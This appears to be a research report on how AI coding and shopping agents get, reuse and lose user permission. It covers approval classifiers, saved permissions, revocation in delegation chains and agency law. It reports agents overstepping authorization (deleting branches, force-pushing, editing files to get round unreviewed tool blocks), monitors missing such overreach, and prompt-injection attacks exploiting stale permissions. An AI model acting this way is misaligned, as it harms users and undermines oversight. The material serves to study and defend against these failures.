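Anthropic's central rule is that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise". An action isn't authorized just because it would help with the user's goal. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

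The classifier applies this rule along with two kinds of block, which Anthropic describes in its configuration guide. The user can't lift a hard block in auto mode, however clearly she asks. The built-in hard block covers sending private data outside the organization. She can lift a soft block, which covers destructive actions, if her message "directly and specifically" describes what the agent is about to do. Organizations can also write standing exceptions to soft blocks.

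One soft block covers force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code.

| What the user says | What the agent tries | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up the repo" | Force-push | Block |
| "You can force-push" | Force-push a branch she hasn't named | Block |
| "Force-push this branch" | Force-push that branch | Allow |
| Nothing further | Force-push it again later | Block, unless her approval was a standing one |
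| "Don't push" | An ordinary push, which needs no special approval | Block |

These decisions are close to the uniqueness requirement of Apeiron and colleagues, since each approval covers a particular action on a particular resource. Anthropic is stricter about conditions. In Apeiron's model, an authorization takes effect as soon as its condition is true. Under Anthropic's rule, if the user says "wait until I review before deploying", the ban lasts until she lifts it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition is met. An agent told not to invite Ben until Chloe confirms would therefore still need the organizer's approval after Chloe had confirmed. This requires an extra message, but the classifier doesn't receive Chloe's reply, so it couldn't check the agent's claim that she had confirmed.

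The rule about questions protects only against actions that reach the classifier. If the user asks why a function is slow and the agent rewrites it, the edit goes through without review because it stays inside the project. Lim and Neo (2026) tested for this kind of mistake in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* by having a simulated user continue 100 real coding sessions with only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested. None of the three came from Anthropic, so the study doesn't show how often Claude does this.

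### Two vague requests

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and it may exist on the user's own computer, a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

"Clean up" can naturally mean deleting something, but the user hadn't said which branches were old or whether she meant the ones on the server. The agent made both choices itself, so under the rule she had authorized neither. Anthropic says auto mode would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and she may have meant only her local branches. She could have settled both questions by writing "Delete the remote branches login-test and old-menu".

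In another case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent looked up the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user's request made the action clear, so the agent guessed only the target. If the job belonged to a colleague, the user had no right to cancel it. Auto mode would block this too, but it lets an agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, where there is no need to guess whose they are.

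*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that unclear targets are more dangerous than unclear actions. The researchers gave agents 2,208 versions of 69 tasks, such as deleting stale branches, and varied how clearly the instruction stated the action and the target. The agents ran without approval checks. When the instruction named the target exactly, agents made only the intended change in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest targets, that rate fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of such runs the agent changed something the user hadn't meant. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the success rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared or live system as when it would stay contained (64.0% against 65.5%). The study used mostly small models, so the rates may not hold for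 stronger ones.

An agent told to "cancel my job" should probably ask which job the user means. In the same study, one agent asked a question in 44.5% of runs and another in only 1.7%. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, although it may still ask after a block. That suits people who want fewer interruptions, but it is a poor default when only the user knows the missing detail.

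Users can prevent some of this by stating limits in advance. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt explicitly stated what the user consented to. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of cases without the statement and in none with it. These runs had no approval checks, so the 17.1% figure is unrelated to the classifier's error rate.

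### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. The classifier's first stage, a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, would have blocked 8.5% on its own. The second stage uses step-by-step reasoning to review only the actions that the first stage flags. A wrong block usually does little harm because the agent tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

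Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far while trying to help. It missed 17% of them (9 actions). Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

The true rate could be worse than this sample suggests. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or a later review flagged, so it omits overreach that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest kind to recognize. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage.

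Even if the classifier rarely blocks authorized actions, most of its blocks could be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 oversteps what the user authorized, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would stop about 8 of the 10 that overstep and about 40 that don't, so five blocks in six would be wrong. The one-in-1,000 rate is an assumption, but overstepping would have to be several times more common for most blocks to be correct.

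When auto mode launched, Willison quoted a warning in its documentation that some risky actions might get through "if user intent is ambiguous". *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. One reason is that 36.8% of the changes agents made were file edits in the project, which auto mode's classifier never reviewed. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents often achieved the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3% of those that overstepped and wrongly blocked 31.9% of those that didn't.

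Ji, Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different work. Anthropic's sample came from everyday sessions at one company, while the stress test used prompts that were deliberately unclear about scope or risk. The stress test also dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. A user who often gives instructions like "clean up old branches" should still expect a miss rate above 17%.

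### Approval for something else

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but accepted something that looked like approval without checking that it covered the action. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues review before adding them to the project. The classifier accepted this as permission to force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

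Unlike a formal attenuation check, the classifier has to compare a command with a sentence the user wrote. The command may serve the purpose of that sentence without being permitted by it. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions and hasn't found a change that helps more than it hurts. A stricter reading of what the user wrote would probably block many ordinary steps that users want but never spell out.

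The classifier had a lower miss rate, 11%, in the later experiment with paid testers, but those commands were clearly dangerous, so it could catch them just by recognizing the danger. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that the classifier has overcome this problem.

A user can also authorize a command without knowing what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks the agent to update a database by running "make migrate", which also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, and on the wording alone that was right, since she had named it exactly. But her consent rested on a false belief about what the command did, so it fails Singh's truth criterion.

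Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated environment and then shows a reviewing model what changed. If the reviewer rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. In tasks where a requested tool secretly destroyed a file, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper cut the share that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both the agent and the reviewer were models from other companies, so 62.7% isn't an estimate for Claude. The comparison shows how much a reviewer can miss when it is given only the user's request and the command's name.

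### When the instruction comes from another agent

Delegation can make a vague request look specific. Suppose the user says "clean up old branches" and the main agent tells a subagent, "Delete the remote branches login-test, old-menu and beta." The subagent sees this message where the user's messages normally appear. The message names the action and every target, so it would count as explicit intent, although the user named none of those branches.

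Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the delegated task before the subagent starts. At that point, the classifier can still recognize the instruction as the main agent's choice and compare it with what the user said. If the user's words don't cover the task, the classifier can refuse the delegation. Once the subagent starts, each of its actions goes through the same steps as the main agent's.

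When the subagent finishes, the classifier checks again, because something the subagent read may have diverted it from its task. The classifier reviews the subagent's actions and final report before the main agent reads the report. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning but still delivers the report. The warning can stop the main agent from relying on bad work but can't undo actions such as deleting a branch, so the check at delegation matters most for irreversible actions.

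That check depends on whether a general request covers a specific plan, which is the judgement the classifier most often gets wrong. If it wrongly lets the plan through, later checks will compare the subagent's actions with an instruction that names them, even though the user's request didn't. The subagent is then like Bolinger's doctor, who operates relying on a form the patient never signed. Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for hand-overs. Each further subagent in a longer chain would raise the same problem, which is another reason to include the user's original request in every check.

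### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with manual approval in real use. Anthropic used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, such as for deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

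Anthropic didn't assign users to modes at random for this comparison, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, and mistakes in those changes are more likely to score 7 or higher.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and 381 manual ones, including all 24 harmful sessions in each mode, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

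The grading model may also share the classifier's weakness. If it accepts "clean up the PR" as a request to force-push, it won't count the resulting harm as unrequested. That error would make auto mode look better in the comparison, because the classifier tends to let those actions through. The comparison is still some evidence that replacing manual approval with auto mode doesn't make serious overreach more common, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

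### Cursor and Codex

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar system called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer is lenient when little is at stake and requires a clearer signal from the user when the consequences would be worse. It reviews only a small share of actions, because many commands are on a list of permitted ones or run in a sandbox, which limits what they can affect. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent can often find another way after a block, so only about 7% of chats include an interruption.

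Cursor's 4% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%. Cursor's figure is the share of examined actions that its reviewer blocked, rightly or wrongly, whereas Anthropic's counts only ordinary actions blocked by mistake. Cursor tested its reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions and on invented dangerous cases, but it hasn't published how many overreaching actions the reviewer misses, and the 4% doesn't measure this.

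Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, so it can see what a script contains. That should help with commands like "make migrate", but it may also make the reviewer too cautious. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that a model that predicted a command's effects from the files involved prevented about as much harm as one that observed the effects. But the predicting model blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 1.0% for the observing model. Cursor's developers also looked for cases where the reviewer allowed an action on some runs and blocked it on others, treating the same words from the user as permission only some of the time.

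OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a reviewer, also called Auto-review, that examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. It may approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, the reviewer allowed 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved and denied 90.3% of invented cases of overreach.

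| | Claude Code auto mode | Cursor Auto-review | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the reviewer uses | User's messages, agent's actions, project instructions | The action, the user's request, files it opens | User's messages, agent's visible updates, actions and their results |
| Published blocking rate | 0.4% of ordinary actions | About 4% of reviewed actions | 0.9% of reviewed actions that users had approved |
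| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | Not published | 9.7% of invented cases |

The miss rates for Claude Code and Codex don't show which reviewer is better, because invented cases may be easier to recognize than real ones, and Codex's 9.7% lies within the interval around Claude Code's 17%.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex user can pick a denied action from a list and approve it. The approval covers only one retry of that exact action in the same context, not similar actions later. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse if a policy set by OpenAI or the user's employer doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

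## Withdrawal and expiry in working systems

Codex users can also give an approval that lasts much longer than one retry. If a user chooses to keep allowing a command, Codex saves a rule containing the command's opening words, but not the task, the project or her reason for agreeing. The rule then applies in her other projects. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this residual authority, a permission that still works after the circumstances that justified it have changed.

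### Old permissions in coding agents

Zhang and colleagues read the source code of eight production coding agents. In each, they found where the agent decides whether to ask the user, then traced back to any earlier approval that could make asking unnecessary. They recorded which details of that approval the agent had kept, and checked their reading by running the software and changing one detail of an action at a time. Four of the eight save approvals as rules that later tasks can reuse.

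They then let these rules build up over 64 ordinary tasks and examined later actions that would have needed approval in a fresh installation.

| Agent | What the saved rule keeps | Later actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the command | 84% |
| Codex | The command's opening words | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project | 11% |

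Goose reached 100% after a single task because approving one shell command approves them all. In Gemini CLI, permission to change one file's access settings extends to every file.

The percentages measure convenience as well as risk. For every 100 questions the user could be asked, Goose's rules spare her all 100 and Codex's spare her 12. She would probably have agreed to most of the later actions, since they came from ordinary work, but the same rules would also let through an action she would refuse.

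To measure that risk, Zhang and colleagues used 508 test cases in which malicious text tries to make an agent do something harmful. They combined six language models with simulated approval rules, and chose the tasks that produced the saved permissions without checking whether those permissions would help an attack. With no saved permissions, no attack succeeded. After 64 tasks in which approvals covered a whole tool, attacks succeeded in 11.4% to 35.1% of cases for four of the models. The other two models rarely attempted the harmful action, so their rates stayed at or near zero.

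When a saved approval covered only a limited scope, such as one email domain, the rates for the four affected models fell to between 1.6% and 11.6%. When it covered only the exact resource, such as one recipient, they fell to between 1.2% and 3.9%. Limiting approvals to the current task necessarily brought the rates to zero, because every harmful action in the test lay outside that task.

The simulation treats every approval prompt as a refusal, which overstates how many attacks the prompts prevent. If users approved 86% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, a new prompt would prevent only about one attack in seven. Removing the saved permissions would then lower the attack success rate for the worst-affected model by about 5 percentage points instead of 35.

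Zhang and colleagues also tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose themselves on 55 cases in which the approved action stayed the same but something it depended on, such as the contents of a file, had changed. Saved permissions raised the success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average, with the largest effect in Goose and the smallest in Codex. The researchers kept only cases in which the change was shown to alter what the action did, so the average isn't an estimate for everyday work. The results do show why even exact matching isn't enough. The researchers suggest that agents store the conditions that an approval depended on and ask again when those change, but nobody has yet worked out which conditions to store for each kind of tool.

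### When a withdrawal has to travel

Deleting a saved rule ends a permission on one computer, but in a delegation chain the withdrawal has to reach every agent that relies on the permission. Jenkins and colleagues warn in their July 2026 review that it may not. If a user withdraws partway through a task, another agent may carry on as if she still consents, and others may already have received and stored her data. Even a reversed transaction can leave traces. Data is also harder to delete when an agent has built it into its working memory.

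An agent's actions can still take effect after a system has confirmed receiving a withdrawal of consent. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) showed this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* using eight gateways, programs that check an agent's permission before it uses a tool. Two servers each passed withdrawals on to four of them. One server stored a withdrawal and sent the sender a confirmation but could not reach its gateways, and 112 of the next 225 actions still took effect. The proportion is about half because the researchers had cut off half the gateways, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens. Liu and colleagues would call a withdrawal complete only when every gateway confirms that it is enforcing the withdrawal and a separate check finds no further effects.

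Withdrawing consent may also fail to stop work already under way. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks for building agents. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, depending on how the tool ran. The tests were designed to expose this fault, so they show that it exists but not how common it is. Khan's remedy is to route every action through a separate gate. The gate blocked all the violations measured and added about a millisecond per action, but it can't stop an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

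Agent2Agent, the protocol for passing tasks between agents, offers no stronger guarantee. According to *Airlock* (2026), an agent that receives a cancellation request will attempt it, "but success is not guaranteed", and the operator has to cancel tasks one by one. An agent's key may also keep working for hours after someone revokes the permission behind it. In ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?*, Harry Varatharasan of ComplyCube calls such authority "stale", even if the agent is genuine and well-behaved.

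### Nina cancels a trip

Suppose Nina asks her assistant to arrange a weekend away. The assistant gives the bookings to a booking agent at another company, which gives the airport transfer to a transfer agent at a third. At 10:20, Nina decides not to go and presses Stop.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:05 | The assistant adds the trip to Nina's calendar |
| 10:10 | The booking agent reserves a hotel room, with free cancellation until 18:00 |
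| 10:15 | The transfer agent sends Nina's phone number to three taxi firms |
| 10:19 | The booking agent submits an $80 payment for a non-refundable ticket |
| 10:20 | Nina presses Stop, and the assistant tells the booking agent |
| 10:21 | The payment goes through, and the transfer agent contacts a fourth taxi firm |
| 10:22 | The transfer agent hears of the withdrawal and stops |

| Agent | What it can stop | What it can undo | What it can only report |
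|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The rest of the planning, and an open request to share her passport number | The calendar entries | Which details it gave the booking agent |
| Booking agent | Purchases it hasn't submitted | The hotel reservation | The $80 ticket |
| Transfer agent | Contact with more taxi firms | Nothing for certain, though it can ask the firms to delete her number | That four firms have her number, one of them since she withdrew |

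The assistant has the easiest job, but it can still make two mistakes. It might leave the passport request on the screen, where Nina could click "allow" by accident. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists this as a known fault, in which a late approval runs a step after the user has stopped the task. The assistant might also restore the whole calendar to its state at 10:00 instead of deleting only the entries it added, which would erase the dentist appointment that Nina's partner entered at 10:12.

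Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have a full record of that state, the agent must be able to restore it on its own, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the change. The calendar entries can meet all three. The hotel reservation can't, because the hotel has seen Nina's name and may have turned another guest away. Cancelling compensates for the booking but doesn't erase it. The transfer agent also can't take back Nina's number from the taxi firms.

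Actions that nobody can undo may be common. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that can change something, they put 115 in the least recoverable class. These ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than in the draft.

The ticket and the fourth taxi firm both involve something that happened after 10:20, but Nina's consent was still in force when the booking agent submitted the payment. If the agent could no longer recall the payment at 10:20, it did nothing wrong. The transfer agent disclosed her number to the fourth firm without her consent, although, like Bolinger's doctor, it had no way to detect this. Even where the law gives Nina a right to withdraw, using it can't undo that disclosure.

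Faster messages would help, but a design that needs no message might be better. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that lapse unless the agent above keeps renewing them. If each credential lasted 20 seconds, the booking agent's would lapse by 10:20:20 and the transfer agent's by 10:20:40, before it contacted the fourth firm. But a brief loss of connection would also stop work that Nina still wanted.

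Stopping everything the booking agent is doing would be too broad, because Nina's employer may have separately authorized it to arrange a work trip. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes withdrawing a single link in the chain, so that an agent with another valid source of authority can continue under that source. The booking agent must then keep the two jobs separate, or it could use the employer's permission to finish the weekend booking.

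#### What "stopped" should mean

After pressing Stop, Nina needs to know whether anything can still happen under the permission she withdrew. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, distinguish three answers: no, yes, or nobody can tell. If the transfer agent's company doesn't reply, nobody can tell, however long the assistant waits. In Zhu and Wang's scripted tests, cancelling a task did not prevent an action that was already scheduled, but the action failed when the service itself also refused the old permission.

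Even the first answer, that the permission is finished, doesn't rule out that an agent used it after Nina withdrew it. Zhu and Wang's method can still certify the permission as finished if that use happened before the service began refusing the permission and the record accounts for the use. The disclosure to the fourth taxi firm could fit that description. This makes sense for a security certificate, which is about what can still happen, but Nina also needs to know what happened without her consent.

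*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences rather than the commands that ran. For Nina, the message might be: "Hotel cancelled. You have paid $80 for a ticket we can't refund. Four taxi firms have your number, and one received it after you pressed Stop." *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a similar screen that previews what the system can restore and marks the effects it can't reverse. Few systems could produce this message today. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that rollback is the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and reversing effects outside the system is rarer still.

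### Four rules for how long consent lasts

Nina knew she wanted to withdraw, but people often stop thinking about a permission. The formal model by Apeiron and colleagues keeps a consent active until someone ends it or an agreed event occurs, while other designs make it expire sooner.

The drawbacks are easiest to compare in an example. Suppose Nina lets an agent read her bank statements to prepare a weekly budget. After week 18 she no longer wants it to have access. She doesn't think to say so unless it asks, but she answers every question correctly. The company replaces the agent's model at the end of weeks 10 and 30. The table covers one year and includes the first request for consent in its counts.

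| Consent lasts | Questions | Weeks of unwanted access | If the agent starts using the statements for loan offers in week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until withdrawn | 1 | 34 | Doesn't ask |
| Four weeks | 6 | 2 | Asks at the end of week 8, perhaps only about continuing |
| One task | 19 | 0 | Asks, if each request states the purpose |
| Until the agent or purpose changes | 3 | 12 | Asks at once, which adds a question |

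**Consent until withdrawn** requires almost no attention and suits permissions that do little harm if forgotten. It is a poor rule for bank statements, because Nina is protected only if she remembers a choice she made months ago.

**Consent that expires by time** limits how long a mistake can last, but the expiry date is unrelated to a user's reasons for consenting. Her permission can run out partway through a budget she still wants, or last for weeks after she loses interest. A shorter period reduces the time that permission outlasts her interest, but makes it more likely to interrupt work she wants.

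**Consent for one task** fits Nina's reasons best, and it was the only rule Zhang and colleagues tested that eliminated the reuse of old permissions. They acknowledge that it defeats the purpose of saving permissions. Nineteen questions a year is bearable for one permission, but with 50 such permissions Nina would face 950 and would probably stop reading them. The rule also needs a clear end to each task, which an agent that runs all the time may not have. *Lingering Authority* (2026) goes further, with a rule that removes a temporary permission once the step that justified it is over, even if the task continues.

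**Consent renewed after a change** means that the software asks again when there is something new to decide. Its weakness is that the software has to detect the change. A replaced model is easy to detect, but a new purpose may not be, and in this example the change was in Nina's mind. The number of questions also depends on what counts as a change. Anumati's triggers include any edit to the agent's instructions, so a company that edits them every week would ask Nina about as often as it would under the one-task rule.

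#### Checks that don't interrupt anyone

A short-lived credential can renew automatically, without any action from Nina, for as long as her consent is on record. This limits how long an agent can act after she withdraws consent. It doesn't help if she has forgotten that she consented, because her consent stays on record and the credential keeps renewing.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated this kind of expiry for an agent that performs 100 actions per unit of time. With a credential that lasts 60 units, the number of actions after a withdrawal can reach

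100 × 60 = 6,000

Sending an immediate notice that took five time units to arrive cut this to 500. A credential that expired after 50 uses cut it to 50, however fast the agent worked. That credential required one automatic check every 50 actions, an overhead of 2%, which rose to 10% for a credential with ten uses.

The advantage disappeared in a slower simulation with a three-step delegation chain. Limiting uses allowed 32 unauthorized actions on average, compared with 30 for expiry by time and 15 for immediate notice. The limit applies to each credential separately, so three agents with 50 uses each could take 150 actions. Parakhin also notes that the limit restricts the number of actions, not the harm they do, and that revoking a credential doesn't erase what was learned with it. One use was enough to give the fourth taxi firm Nina's number.

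Automatic expiry and the rules for asking people therefore solve different problems, and a system can use both. For the bank statements, it could sensibly renew credentials every few minutes, ask the person whenever the purpose changes, and remind them every few months that access is still on. Payments and disclosures to new parties justify asking for consent for each task, because a withdrawal may arrive too late to stop them.

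## What courts and statutes say about agents acting with permission

Courts settled disputes about brokers, employees and other human agents long before people delegated purchases to software. Their rules are useful evidence because somebody had to bear a loss in each dispute. The rules also distinguish between being bound, being liable and having consented, which the word "authorized" tends to blur. A person is bound if others can enforce a contract against her, and liable if she must pay for a harm or a broken duty. She has consented only if she gave permission herself. A single purchase can bind one person and make another liable even if nobody consented to it.

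### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to act. He has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes he may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

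Suppose Nina asks a human assistant to find a shirt but not to buy it, and he buys one on her account. He has no actual authority to buy it. But if she once told the shop that he could place orders, and never told it otherwise, the shop can reasonably believe he still has permission. The sale then binds Nina, even though she didn't consent to it. The assistant has broken his duty to follow her instructions, so he may have to compensate her.

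*Apparent Agency*, a jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, adds that this authority can never arise solely from the alleged agent's acts. So a subagent's message that "Nina approved this" would not bind her on its own. Bolinger reaches a similar result about the unsigned consent form.

Nina can revoke an ordinary agent's authority at any time, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. If the transfer agent in her cancelled trip had been a person, American courts would probably have treated its message to the fourth taxi firm as authorized, even though Nina had already withdrawn her consent. Apparent authority can last even longer, because it ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority, so Nina may have to tell the shop as well as the assistant that she has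 withdrawn her consent.

Actual authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. None of the four rules for how long consent lasts works quite like this. A bookkeeper whose client has ignored her last ten budgets might have to stop reading the client's bank statements, even though nobody set an expiry date. She uses her prediction of what the client wants only to end a permission, not to create one. This seems a good rule for software too, because an agent that wrongly concludes a permission has ended usually just has to ask one extra question.

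### When an agent may appoint a subagent

The American Law Institute's rule is that an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. California Civil Code section 2349 is more detailed. Unless the principal has forbidden it, an agent may delegate in four cases:

- The act is purely mechanical.
- The agent cannot do it himself, and the subagent lawfully can.
- Delegating such acts is the local custom.
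- The principal has specially authorized the delegation.

This is close to the middle view of whether consent carries over, with some common-sense exceptions. An assistant could hand a colleague the task of sending the organizer's invitations to a fixed list, because that looks mechanical, but deciding whom to invite does not. Custom is the hardest case to apply to software, because people have had little time to form settled expectations about which agents bring in others.

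If an agent had no right to appoint a subagent, section 2350 of the California Civil Code treats the subagent as working for the agent alone and says that the principal "has no connection" with the subagent. Under section 2351, which dates from 1872, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the first agent does, and the first agent is not responsible to outsiders for what the subagent does. The American Law Institute still holds the first agent responsible to the principal. An unwelcome guest might therefore have no claim against the organizer's assistant, even though the organizer has one.

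Under section 2304 of the California Civil Code, a principal can't delegate acts to which they must give personal attention. Consenting to the use of personal data may be one of these acts.

### Which parts transfer to software

The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent agrees to act for the principal and under her control. Software isn't a legal person and can't agree to anything in this sense. In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) writes that a computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary.

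The rules about binding the principal are the easiest to apply to software, because courts can treat the software's action as the user's own. The test for apparent authority also works when the agent is not a legal person, since it concerns what the user communicated and what the shop reasonably believed. A court could ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the user's instructions, since it would be a stretch to ask what a program "reasonably believes".

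Under section 2342 of the California Civil Code, anyone who acts as an agent guarantees that he has the authority he claims. An AI agent has no money to honour that guarantee, so any claim has to be made against the user, the developer or the company that runs it. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm.

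The company behind the software may also be an agent in the full legal sense. PYMNTS describes a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. A court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it, which could make Workday directly liable. This fits the suggestion that a delegation chain is best seen as a chain of organizations. If Nina's assistant and the shopping agent belong to different companies, the rules on subagents can apply to the companies even though they can't apply to the programs.

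Treating the company as an agent would also impose a duty of loyalty on it. A human agent may not take a commission from a shop unless his principal consents. He must first disclose every fact that would reasonably affect her decision, and her consent must cover a specific transaction or a type of transaction she could expect. A line in the terms of service that allows "compensation from partners" would probably not meet that standard. Whether companies that offer shopping agents owe their users this duty is still uncertain, and many will try to disclaim it.

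### Contracts that no person has read

US law has had a rule about contracts made by software since 1999, when a national commission drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). At the time, automated contracting often meant one company's computer reordering stock from another's. The Act calls such programs "electronic agents", though the name doesn't make them agents under agency law. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the Act, and that it applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically.

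Section 14 contains three rules. In the version in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, for instance if she freely does something she has reason to know will complete the deal. Under the third rule, which PocketLaw's *Automated transaction* reproduces in full, the law that would ordinarily govern the contract's terms determines them.

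Nina's agent can therefore bind her to a refund policy that neither she nor anyone at the shop has looked at. But section 14 provides only that a contract "may be formed" this way. That removes the objection that no human took part, but other objections remain. The federal E-SIGN Act makes this limit explicit by upholding contracts formed by electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. If someone hijacks the agent, or the agent buys a shirt after Nina told it not to, a court still has to decide whether the order counts as hers.

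UETA offers little help with an agent's mistakes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* looks to it to determine whether users must pay for erroneous purchases. Section 10 lets a person undo her own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it, she acts promptly, and she hasn't benefited from the goods. This protects Nina if she types 11 shirts instead of 1 and the shop's software never shows her a confirmation page. But if her own agent orders 11, the error isn't obviously hers, and the shop may have shown the agent a confirmation page.

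### Can an agent's click be consent under the GDPR?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much more demanding. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative act. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The company using the data must be able to show that she consented.

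Companies don't need consent for every use of data. A shop can use Nina's address to deliver a shirt because the contract requires it, but it typically needs her consent to track her for advertising. A checkout page may therefore show two buttons labelled "I agree", one for the sale and one for the tracking, and an agent may click both within a second. The table compares the two agreements, using American law for the sale.

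| | Agreeing to the sale | Consenting to tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Must Nina know the terms? | No, an electronic agent can form the contract without her | Yes, consent must be informed |
| What if the agent went beyond her instructions? | Apparent authority may still bind her | The GDPR has no equivalent rule |
| Who bears the risk of a false yes? | Often Nina | Mainly the company using the data |
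| Can she change her mind? | Only if the contract or consumer law lets her | Yes, at any time |

The GDPR doesn't mention software agents, so lawyers can read it in different ways. On one reading, the agent is a messenger. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, argues that in European law "someone always consents", either the user or her representative, because an AI agent has no will of its own. Rida is writing mainly about contracts, but the argument extends to personal data. The GDPR's introductory recitals give it some support by allowing a person to consent by choosing technical settings. If Nina tells her agent to accept audience measurement on her newspaper's website and refuse everything else, the agent passes on a decision she has already made when it clicks.

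On the opposite reading, consent is a personal act that nobody can perform for Nina. The recitals also state that informed consent requires her to know at least who will use her data and for what purposes. She is no better informed if her agent reads all 40 pages of a privacy notice. An instruction such as "accept whatever the site needs" doesn't meet the requirement either, because it names no company or purpose.

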